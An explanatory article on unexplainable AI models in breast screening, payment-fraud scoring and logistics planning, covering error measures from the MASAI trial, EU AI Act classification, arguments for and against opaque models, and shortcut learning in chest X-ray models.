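# Unexplainable AI in medical imaging, fraud detection and logistics: accepted uses, remaining risks and safeguards

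## What an unexplainable model is and how its output becomes a decision

An opaque model, or black box, is a computer model whose route from input to output people cannot follow well enough to judge whether its reasoning is sound. Hospitals use such models to help read scans, banks and payment companies use them to catch fraud, and retailers and freight companies use them to forecast demand and plan routes. Developers build these models through machine learning. They collect past cases with known answers and run a program that adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs come close to those answers, so they do not write the rules themselves.

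An interpretable model is built so that a person can follow how it reaches each output. For example, a scorecard might give a patient two points for being over 60 and three for an earlier cancer. Anyone can add up the points and dispute them.

### Opacity and secrecy

A deep neural network that scores mammograms receives each image as a grid of brightness values. The first layer multiplies small patches of the grid by numbers called weights and adds up the results. Many more layers each do the same to the output of the previous one, and the last produces the score. Training sets the weights. It usually starts from random values, compares the score for each past image with the reference standard (for breast cancer, a biopsy result) and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. Transpara, a commercial mammography system, was trained and tested on more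 than 200,000 examinations from more than ten countries, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), the first report from MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial.

Developers typically do not decide the final values of a model's parameters and have limited influence on how it solves its problem, as *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out. They can print out every weight and, given enough years, repeat the arithmetic by hand, but this would not give them an explanation such as "this scan scored high because of the ragged edge at the upper left". *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this difficulty in understanding the finished network prediction opacity. It distinguishes this from learning opacity, the difficulty of understanding how training produced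 the network, which may affect even designers with full access to the training process.

Ensembles of decision trees, common in fraud detection, are opaque because they combine so many trees. A single tree is easy to read. It applies a few checks, such as whether the amount is over €500, whether the card is new to the shop and whether the delivery address is abroad. A random forest averages the outputs of hundreds or thousands of such trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. If 500 trees each apply ten checks, one score depends on 5,000 results. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, estimates that people can hold about seven rules in mind.

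Developers accept all this for the sake of accuracy, but opaque models are not always more accurate. The INSEAD Knowledge article reports a comparison of models on nearly 100 standard datasets, in which a more explainable model was no less accurate for almost 70% of them. Images are the main exception, and the article acknowledges that an opaque model may be the only feasible option for image-based diagnosis. Fraud models work mostly on tabular data (amounts, times, addresses), so a bank that prefers an opaque one should show that it is more accurate on the bank's own payments. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats opacity as a matter of responsibility, since whoever chooses the algorithm controls how opaque it is, and opacity may help that person avoid accountability.

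A model can also be opaque to outsiders because its owner keeps it secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes models too complicated for a human to understand from models that a company keeps proprietary. Her example of a secret model that is probably not complicated is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Outsiders at least know which variables go into a complicated but public model, whereas they may not even be able to run test cases on a secret one. Rudin adds that secrecy can also lead to complexity, because a competitor could easily reverse-engineer a very short model, so the vendor has a reason to make it longer.

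The remedy depends on the source of the opacity. A vendor could end the secrecy of a simple scoring rule by publishing it, but publishing the weights of a deep network would do little to help users understand it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites another source of opacity from Burrell (2016), technical illiteracy, which teaching can reduce. One product can be opaque for several reasons. Transpara is a deep network, and the second MASAI report, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), states that its source code cannot be shared because the software is commercial.

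### From score to action

A model's output is usually one number, and the harm or good it does depends on what people and other software do next.

In MASAI, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Ordinary Swedish practice is to have two radiologists read every examination. The radiologists knew the score but first read the images unaided. For scores of 8 and above, they then switched on marks that highlighted suspicious spots. They could take a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues, and they alone decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The score therefore determined how much human attention an examination received. Using it this way cut the number of readings by 44.2%, from 109,692 to 61,248.

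Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, put the pace of reading screening images at Linköping University Hospital at 29 women an hour, or about two minutes each. Further imaging or a biopsy corrects a needless recall, though the woman has still had the worry. But a cancer that a single reader misses goes undetected until symptoms appear or the next screening invitation arrives, one and a half to two years later for most women.

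Payments are scored far faster, with Visa advertising that its service evaluates more than 500 attributes of a transaction in about a millisecond. According to a description in The Asian Banker, Visa passes the score to the cardholder's bank, which approves the payment, declines it or flags it for follow-up with the customer. The shop's payment processor may also score the payment. Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, rates payments from 0 to 100. Stripe's *Supported attributes* lists the default thresholds as 65 for elevated risk and 75 for highest risk. Software automatically blocks payments in the highest-risk group. Elevated-risk payments go through by default, and a business on a suitable plan can review them afterwards. The sample record in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* shows a payment with a score of 68 that the card network has approved and that is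 in a manual review queue. The shop can hold back the parcel while the payment is in the queue.

Businesses can change these cut-offs themselves, but Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* recommends that they choose a general risk setting and let "individualized machine learning" work out the details. A second model then helps determine what action follows from the first model's output.

A merchant can only partly undo a block. Adding a wrongly blocked customer to an allow list protects only later payment attempts and does not retry the lost payment, so the customer has to come back, according to Hint's *Stripe risk evaluations of payment methods*, a help page for users of one software company. The merchant may also never learn that the block was a mistake, because there is no completed payment to show that the customer was honest.

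Logistics models mostly work over hours and days. Suppose a model forecasts that a shop will sell 120 crates of strawberries next week, and the shop has 40. Ordering software requests the other 80, perhaps with a margin, warehouse staff pick them and a driver delivers them. A planner can change the order cheaply until the lorry leaves. After that, a correction requires another trip, and unsold strawberries rot. A route plan goes to a dispatcher or to the driver's screen. The driver can often leave the route within minutes of seeing a closed road, but can't recover the hours already driven. Feedback on a forecast takes only a week, when the sales figures show how far off it was, compared with two years for a breast-screening programme.

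### Counting the errors

The first step in deciding whether to trust such outputs is to count how often they are right and wrong. The AI-supported group in the MASAI trial provides a complete set of counts. Hernström and colleagues reported 338 cancers among 1,110 recalled women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after a scan that led to no diagnosis. The remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

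| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 338 (true positives) | 772 (false positives) | 1,110 |
| Not recalled | 82 (false negatives) | 51,851 (true negatives) | 51,933 |
| Total | 420 | 52,623 | 53,043 |

Three measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the procedure flags, is true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 338 ÷ 420 = 80.5%. Fraud teams call it recall.
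- Specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, is true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives) = 51,851 ÷ 52,623 = 98.5%.
- Precision, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 338 ÷ 1,110 = 30.5%.

The sensitivity and specificity match the trial's final results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Two radiologists without the software reached a sensitivity of 73.8% at the same specificity. The figures for AI-supported screening measure the whole procedure, including the radiologists' work, and give little indication of how Transpara would perform alone.

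Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, would be very misleading here. The procedure was right for 98.4% of the women, but a rule that declared every woman healthy would have been right for 99.2% and found no cancer. Precision can also mislead, because it falls as true cases become rarer, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This matters a great deal for fraud detection.

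All these measures depend on the threshold, the score above which a case triggers an action. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. Medical evidence alone does not determine the threshold. MASAI assigned a second reader only to examinations that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total, while Linköping uses two readers for scores of 8 to 10, about 30% of examinations according to Lyth and colleagues. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* describes another breast-screening site, where staff could not have kept up with the extra reviews that the pilot threshold would have produced in routine use. The team tightened the threshold before going live, and the software then flagged 7.4% of cases, down from 11.2% in the extended pilot.

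A model is well calibrated if about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% turn out positive, and likewise at every other score. A model can rank cases perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving all of a well-calibrated model's scores keeps the cases in the same order but makes the stated probabilities too low. Testing calibration requires a large number of scored cases and their outcomes, but no access to the model's inner workings.

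Many scores are not meant as probabilities. The makers of Transpara calibrated it so that roughly a tenth of examinations fall into each score group. In the trial, the chance of cancer at a score of 10 out of 10 was at most about 11%, although the score sounds like near-certainty. 3,800 women received that score, and there were only 420 cancers in the whole trial. Stripe's scale runs from least risky to riskiest, and a score of 68 need not mean a 68% chance of fraud.

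When a business uses a score to weigh losses, a gap between the score and the actual probability of fraud can cost it money. Suppose a fraudulent payment costs a shop €190 and blocking an honest customer costs it €10. Blocking saves money on average when the probability of fraud, p, satisfies p × 190 > (1 − p) × 10, that is, when p is above 5%. If payments the model scores at 6% are fraudulent only 1% of the time, the shop blocks them all, avoiding an average of €1.90 in fraud per payment but losing €9.90 in honest trade.

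### What a missing explanation adds

None of this depends on the model being unexplainable. Interpretable models miss cancers too, and so do people. In the MASAI trial, there were 93 interval cancers in the group screened without the software and 82 in the group screened with it. Some tumours hardly show on a mammogram, and some fraudulent transactions look exactly like ordinary purchases. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes the view that a model can be shown to be reliable without anyone understanding its inner workings. Medicine has long worked partly this way. TechTarget's *Navigating the black box AI debate in healthcare* quotes specialists who observe that the way Panadol works is also poorly understood.

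If an opaque model were replaced with an interpretable one that made exactly the same mistakes, any harm that remained would come from ordinary error. Four risks would shrink, and these are the ones that the missing explanation adds.

If a model's reasoning were visible, people could see whether it is right for the wrong reasons. A model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Good test results will hide this problem as long as the test data contain the same shortcut. TechTarget reports that researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington audited skin-image classifiers and found that the classifiers relied on both features that dermatologists use and undesirable ones. An interpretable model can contain the same undesirable features, but people can find and remove them.

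Users would also have a better idea which outputs to doubt. Two scans with a score of 10 look alike on the worklist, even if a tumour produced one score and a harmless smudge produced the other. In MASAI, the radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk, except for obvious false positives, and they recalled only 38.9% of that group. They could overrule the software so often because they had the images and the training to read them. A fraud analyst with a score of 68, or a planner with a forecast of 120 crates, may have much less to check the number against.

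An explainable model would be easier to repair. If a scoring card gives too many points for age, its owner can change the points. A network has no such line to correct, so its developers have to look for a pattern in the errors, collect more examples of the kind that went wrong and train it again. They then have to retest everything, because retraining can change outputs that used to be right. Learning opacity makes this harder, since the developers may not know why the earlier training went wrong.

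Finally, an explanation would let the people affected contest a decision. INSEAD Knowledge recounts the case of a woman whom Apple's credit card business refused a higher limit in 2019, although it had offered her husband 20 times hers. Company representatives reportedly told her that they did not know why and that it was "just the algorithm", so she had no stated reason that she could dispute or correct. Customers can be in the same position when a company knows the reason but keeps it secret. According to Swft's *Fraud & Risk Rules*, the documentation of a small checkout service, a shopper whose order scores too high sees only a standard message that the card was declined, even though Stripe's tool can sometimes show which rule triggered the flag, such as one against anonymous internet connections. The shop could choose to pass that reason on, whereas a lender whose own staff cannot trace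 a refusal could not.

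## Which uses are accepted, and on what grounds

Regulators, hospitals and companies accept unexplainable models for particular tasks, with a limit on what the output can do before a person looks at it. No regulator has approved such models in general. Imaging software needs an authorisation or a certificate before its maker can sell it. A bank can normally start using a fraud model without a regulator examining it first, and a haulier can do the same with a route planner.

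Several entries in the table below depend on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), companies may legally sell and use these systems as long as they meet requirements on accuracy and on assessing and reducing risks.

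| Use | What the output may do alone | Who can overrule it | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking or grading suspicious areas on scans | Nothing final; it guides a reader | The radiologist | Medical device; EU high-risk duties from August 2028 |
| Moving urgent scans up the queue | Change the order or speed of reading | The radiologist, who still reads every scan | Medical device; EU high-risk duties from August 2028 |
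| Diabetic eye screening without a human reader | Refer the patient, or advise another test in a year | A specialist after a referral; routinely nobody after an all-clear | Authorised in the US since 2018 |
| Reporting normal chest X-rays (ChestLink) | Issue the final report | A radiologist, if someone reopens the case | European certificate since 2022; EU high-risk duties from August 2028 |
| Payment-fraud scoring | Block a payment or let it through | Bank or shop staff, often only after a complaint | No prior approval; outside the EU high-risk class |
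| Flagging benefit claims for fraud | Send a claim for investigation, which can delay it | The case handler | EU high-risk duties from December 2027, on the draft guidelines' reading |
| Credit scoring of individuals | Support or settle a loan decision, depending on the lender | The lender's staff | EU high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Life and health insurance pricing | Set or suggest a premium | The insurer's staff | EU high-risk duties from December 2027, even with a built-in fraud check |
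| Demand forecasts and route plans | Place orders, assign routes | Planner, dispatcher or driver | No prior approval; normally outside the EU high-risk class |

### Medical imaging

Most imaging software assists a person who reads the scan anyway. Some products mark suspicious spots and others grade how likely a spot is to be cancer. Viz.ai's stroke software, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in February 2018, affects only how soon a specialist is alerted. It searches CT scans for a blocked brain artery and notifies the specialist by phone, while a radiologist reads the scan as usual. Software that reorders a whole worklist carries an extra risk, because moving some scans up moves others down, and a patient whose bleed the software misses may wait longer than before.

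The FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by July 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology, and has grown since. Authorisation allows the maker to sell the device in the United States but does not show that patients benefit from it. Most of the devices came through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The evidence is often a test on stored scans. Such a test can show that the software finds the same tumours as a panel of experts, but it does not change anyone's care, so it cannot show that patients live longer or have fewer needless biopsies. Few of the listed devices have been tested in a trial like MASAI.

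A small number of products work without a doctor having to look at the images. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which looks for retinal damage caused by diabetes. Staff at a general practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or repeating the test in 12 months. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes.

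A specialist examines everyone the software refers, which corrects the false alarms. Nobody routinely checks the people it doesn't refer, so about one in eight people with the disease would go home with a wrong all-clear. The argument for accepting this risk is that many people with diabetes otherwise miss their yearly eye examination altogether, and the disease often progresses slowly enough for the next test to catch it. The product is also limited to one narrow question about one disease, and its inventor, Michael Abràmoff, has argued that the makers of autonomous systems should accept liability for their errors.

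ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 as a class IIb medical device, the second-highest of four risk classes. It writes the final report on chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal and leaves all the others to radiologists. A chest X-ray is normal only if the lungs, the heart, the ribs and everything else in the picture are normal, so ChestLink can be wrong in far more ways than a test for one eye disease.

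Radiologists objected to autonomous radiology software before it reached the market. In June 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of such software without more rigorous testing and surveillance. Radiologists have an obvious interest in the matter, but the best-known independent test of ChestLink gives their caution some support.

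Plesner, Müller, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran the software on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images and all but one of the 617 that the expert readers considered critical. In their original reports, radiologists had identified only 72.3% of the abnormal images. However, this sensitivity required a very strict threshold for calling an image normal, and the software cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, or 7.8% of the total workload. It also cleared ten abnormal images, so about one in 13 of the 130 reports it would have issued alone would have been wrong. That share should be much lower in general practice, where most chest X-rays are normal, and a hospital considering the product would need figures from patients like its own.

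### How the AI Act sorts these uses

The European Commission treats intended purpose as the only test of whether a stand-alone system is high-risk under the EU AI Act. Opacity plays no part in the Act's classification. Annex III lists high-risk purposes in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, and a purpose not listed there is not high-risk under this part of the law. Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's class, because human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

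Credit scoring of individuals is on the list because a score often determines whether someone can get a loan, a flat or a phone contract. The same entry makes an exception for systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud. The Commission's typical example is a tool that spots forged identity papers or altered bank statements in a loan application.

Under the Commission's draft, such a fraud-detection tool stays exempt from the high-risk duties even if the lender later uses its output to judge creditworthiness. An opaque fraud score could therefore contribute to a loan refusal. However, the draft also treats linked systems as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. How these two rules fit together will matter to any lender that feeds one score into another.

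Ordinary payment scoring estimates whether the cardholder really made a purchase, not whether they can repay a debt, so it would fall outside the credit entry even without the exception. European payment rules also require payment providers to monitor transactions for signs of fraud. The Commission takes a similar view of systems used to detect money laundering, which do not count as financial-fraud detection but still fall outside the credit entry unless they also serve to assess creditworthiness.

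Life and health insurance has no such exception. An insurer's pricing model is high-risk even if it also detects fraud, and a fraud tool avoids that classification only if it is a separate system. A health insurer could therefore run two fraud models built in the same way, with the high-risk duties applying only to the one inside its pricing system. The entry covers decisions about whom to insure and at what price. It does not cover software that checks whether a claim is valid after someone has fallen ill, or the pricing of car and home insurance.

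The rules for public benefits are stricter still. In one of the Commission's examples, a system flags sickness benefit applications that show signs of fraud, and a human case handler decides whether each claim is fraudulent. The Commission still classes the system as high-risk because the flag itself can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, such as translating an application. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that this exemption is never available to systems that profile people, and scoring individual claimants for fraud would usually count as profiling.

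A benefits authority may use the same fraud detection technique as a card company. A shopper whose card is declined can usually pay another way, but the Commission observes that benefit claimants typically depend on the money and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority.

The AI Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk if product-safety law requires them to have outside certification. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers this settled since the EU's legislators agreed in May 2026 on an amendment, the Digital Omnibus. Makers must comply with both the AI Act and device law. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) records the industry's disappointment. The industry had lobbied for a single procedure under device law, and industrial AI was given an exemption that medical devices did not get.

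Most logistics planning systems are not classed as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component, but the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), narrows that term. It excludes software intended solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency, which fits a route planner that saves diesel. A planner that assigns routes according to each driver's past behaviour can still be high-risk, because Annex III also covers systems that allocate work based on individual behaviour or evaluate workers' performance.

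The EU AI Act no longer applies directly to some warehouse equipment. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece, objects that the amendment removed machinery, including forklifts whose emergency brakes rely on AI, before machinery law contained equivalent duties. The Commission has until August 2028 to add them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act relies mainly on vehicle legislation for motor vehicles, which include driverless lorries.

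These readings of Annex III come from a draft that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, with comments open until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version, and according to Legal 500, the Commission had not adopted it as of 20 November. The final version will not be binding either. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which accompany the chapter on Annex III, acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

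The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, including credit scoring, insurance pricing and benefit screening, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

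Systems already on the market before these dates stay outside the Act's high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private clinic could buy an opaque diagnostic model in 2027 and use it for years under device law alone. The rule gives makers a reason to launch early and to put off redesigns that would improve the product.

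### The argument for accepting an opaque model

The classification settles which duties apply. It does not settle whether anyone ought to rely on a model whose reasoning they cannot follow. For medicine, the argument that they may goes roughly like this:

1. A doctor may rely on a treatment that good evidence shows to work, even if nobody knows how it works.
2. Evidence can also show that an opaque model is reliable, without anyone following its reasoning.
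3. Such evidence exists for this model, on this task and with patients like these.
4. No interpretable model would do the task as well.
5. So the hospital may use the model for this task.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends the comparison between unexplainable AI and treatments whose workings are unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism. Lithium has been a standard treatment for bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still disagree about why it works. London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation can make people trust a treatment more than they should. For example, doctors used to give the heart drugs encainide and flecainide after heart attacks, reasoning that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent deaths.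 In 1989 a randomised trial found that patients who took them died more often than patients on a placebo.

The comparison with aspirin is limited because a model's output can change with the make of scanner or a software update, whereas aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital. Regulators also usually expect a new drug to have been tested in randomised trials in patients, and most imaging software has not been. London himself wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate. By that standard, a place on the FDA's list would only partly justify using a product in a given hospital, and the hospital would have to supply the rest of the justification.

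In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a person is justified in believing a model's result if the process that produced it gives correct results most of the time. They name four grounds for thinking that it does: formal checks and validation of the software, tests of how stable its results are when conditions vary, its record of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts in the field. They don't include transparency, and argue that if a second algorithm explains the first, users still need a reason to trust the second.

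Test results can tell us about a model even when nobody can see inside it, but they are less informative about individual cases. Suppose a model is right on 90% of all scans. If four-fifths of the scans come from a new machine and the rest from an old one, it could be right on 95% of scans from the new machine and only 70% from the old one. A doctor can use the figure for the patient's machine if someone has tested the machines separately, but a scan belongs to many groups at once (by machine, age, sex, body size and so on), and nobody can test them all. Seeing the model's reasoning would sometimes show the doctor that a case is unusual when the averages do not.

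Durán and Jongsma distinguish believing a result from acting on it. A doctor may be justified in believing a result and still have to decide whether treatment is right for a patient who fears surgery or has only months to live. Their argument therefore supports the imaging aids in the table better than it supports ChestLink, whose output takes effect without a doctor making that judgement.

### Rudin's objection

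Cynthia Rudin argues that complicated models often have little or no advantage over interpretable ones when the data has meaningful columns and developers have prepared it properly. Many models usually fit the same data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple enough for people to read. Readable models also help developers notice faulty data, and correcting it can improve accuracy. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable one performs as well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

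If Rudin is right that an interpretable model can do a given task as well as an unexplainable one, the comparison with aspirin does not justify using the unexplainable one. No doctor would defend a drug with an unknown mechanism by pointing to its good results if an equally good drug with a known mechanism were available. The dispute is therefore largely about whether an equally good interpretable model exists for each task, and the answer differs between medical imaging, fraud detection and logistics.

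On images, interpretable models come close to the accuracy of unexplainable ones but do not always match it. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), a team that included Rudin, built AsymMirai, a simplified version of a network called Mirai that predicts a woman's future risk of breast cancer from her mammograms. AsymMirai bases its score on differences between the left and right breast and can show where the largest difference is. Given one woman who developed cancer within a year and one who did not, Mirai gave the first woman the higher score 84% of the time and AsymMirai 79% of the time. Over five years, the figures were 71% and 66%. Some hospitals might accept this loss of accuracy in return for a reason they can check, although AsymMirai still measures the differences with a network that people cannot follow.

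The diabetic eye system is also less of a black box than its reputation suggests. Separate detectors look for the kinds of damage that eye doctors look for, and another algorithm combines their findings into a result. Developers of imaging software can therefore let people inspect the intermediate findings, even though people cannot follow how the software arrived at each one.

Rudin's case is much stronger on tabular data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain opaque models of who would repay a home loan. Rudin's team instead submitted a fully interpretable model, which was about as accurate as the opaque ones they had tried. But that dataset had about 10,000 applicants and 23 columns, and the applicants were not trying to defeat the model. Payment companies use hundreds of attributes to detect fraud, and fraudsters adapt to whatever gets blocked.

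Small differences in accuracy also matter more when a system handles millions of payments. Suppose a processor handles 10 million honest payments a day. If its opaque model has a specificity of 99.9% and an interpretable one reaches 99.8% at the same sensitivity, the interpretable model wrongly flags 20,000 payments a day instead of 10,000. That could justify the opaque model, but only if the gap is real, which the processor can check by running both models on last month's payments. The fear that fraudsters would exploit a readable model is not a good reason to avoid one, since the bank's staff can read the model without it being made public.

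Unexplainable software is acceptable for most route planning because a dispatcher can check a plan without knowing how the software found it, by adding up the driving hours and comparing the arrival times with the customers' opening hours. It is much harder to tell whether a better plan exists, but missing one wastes time and diesel and does not make the chosen plan unsafe. Rudin's demand for interpretable models applies to high-stakes decisions, and most routing decisions are not high-stakes. The demand is more relevant when the software also decides which drivers get which work, because a driver cannot tell from a finished route whether the work was allocated fairly.

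### What the UK public and professionals said

Acceptance by patients, staff and companies matters too, as well as by philosophers and regulators. In June 2026 the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that advises the country's medical-device regulator, reported what these groups had told it.

Its call for evidence, an online questionnaire open from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026, drew responses from 761 people and organisations. Among patients and members of the public, 77% thought the current rules too loose or somewhat loose. In industry, 65% thought them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Health professionals were more likely to consider the rules loose than restrictive (52% to 37%), while healthcare providers were more likely to consider them restrictive (48% to 38%). The respondents chose to take part after the government,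 the regulator and the commissioners publicised the exercise, so these percentages describe people who already cared about the subject, not the country as a whole.

Two surveys by the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, are better suited to that. One covered 8,000 members of the public and 2,027 NHS staff in 2025 through an online panel, with extra recruitment of people at risk of digital exclusion. The other, in December 2025, covered 2,214 adults from an Ipsos panel recruited by random sampling of addresses. Over a quarter of the Ipsos respondents did not know where the NHS uses AI. Support was highest for administrative tasks and lowest for deciding which patients to see first. Removing human oversight reduced support for every use, most of all for the riskier clinical ones.

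The public is therefore less accepting than the regulators who let software clear eye photographs and chest X-rays on its own. This opposition may soften with experience. In most of the 32 UK studies reviewed for the Commission, respondents were asked about hypothetical uses, and probably few had ever received a screening result from a machine.

The evidence is mixed on how much people value explanations. National Voices, a coalition of health charities, held workshops with 26 people recruited through voluntary organisations: 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. Such exercises often miss these groups. The participants cared more about who would be held responsible for harm than about technical explanations. The Ipsos respondents, however, named explainability among their priorities for regulation, alongside patient safety and accountability. The two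 findings are compatible if people want explanations mainly so that they can hold someone to account.

In focus groups with 117 participants from 31 organisations, health professionals said they would not accept accuracy figures from controlled settings as sufficient and wanted evidence of benefit to real patients. They also wanted tools whose outputs they could understand and challenge, because they expected to remain accountable for decisions that AI had influenced.

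## How medical imaging models can be right for the wrong reasons

During training, any feature that predicts the answer helps a network reduce its errors. A shadow on the lung and a metal letter in the corner of the film help equally if they predict the diagnosis equally well. A model that relies on the letter has learned a shortcut, and it will fail when the letter no longer predicts the disease.

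Scans contain many features that are not signs of disease but predict it when sicker patients go to a particular hospital, ward or machine. Radiographers place a metal L or R beside the patient to mark the left or right side, and the markers vary between hospitals. Machines differ in noise and contrast. Staff use portable machines to X-ray patients who are too ill to leave the ward, which changes the angle of the picture and sometimes the text printed on it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) identifies demographic imbalances and hospital workflows as further sources of such features.

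Testing a model on new scans from the same hospitals reveals whether it has memorised its training cases, but not whether it relies on marks in the scans as a shortcut, because the new scans have the same marks.

### A model that recognises only the hospital

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans, and 40% of the scans from A show disease, compared with 2% of those from B. A model that has learned only to tell the hospitals apart gives every scan from A a high score and every scan from B a low one.

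Researchers usually grade imaging models by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity, the share of diseased scans that the model correctly flags, against the share of healthy scans that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a scan drops. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

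The pooled data contain 420 diseased scans and 1,580 healthy ones, which make 663,600 possible pairs:

| Diseased scan from | Healthy scan from | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 400 × 980 = 392,000 | 1 |
| A | A | 400 × 600 = 240,000 | ½ |
| B | B | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | ½ |
| B | A | 20 × 600 = 12,000 | 0 |

The AUC is (392,000 + 120,000 + 9,800) ÷ 663,600, or about 0.79, the same as AsymMirai's for breast cancers within a year. But within each hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC there is 0.50. A doctor at A learns nothing from the model because its score depends only on the hospital, which she already knows.

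### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found nearly the same thing in real data. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Predicting pneumonia in the NIH and Mount Sinai test images from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

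The team then trained a network on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. For each test set, they chose a threshold that caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might.

| Test images | AUC | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | 0.931 | 70.6% |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 | 45.1% |
| NIH alone | 0.733 | 23.4% |
| Indiana, which supplied no training images | 0.815 | 23.0% |

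The network's AUC in Indiana was about the same as at Mount Sinai and higher than at the NIH, where it had trained, so it had not become worse by moving to Indiana. Much of the pooled score had never reflected skill at reading lungs. A hospital that relied on the pooled figures would expect false alarms for 29% of patients without pneumonia, but in Indiana the rate was 77%.

To test whether the network used the difference between hospitals, Zech and colleagues drew artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When almost all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai (a rate of 9.9%, against 0.1% at the other hospital), the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana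 had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The rise is stronger evidence that the network used the difference, because the researchers had changed little except how the disease was split between the hospitals.

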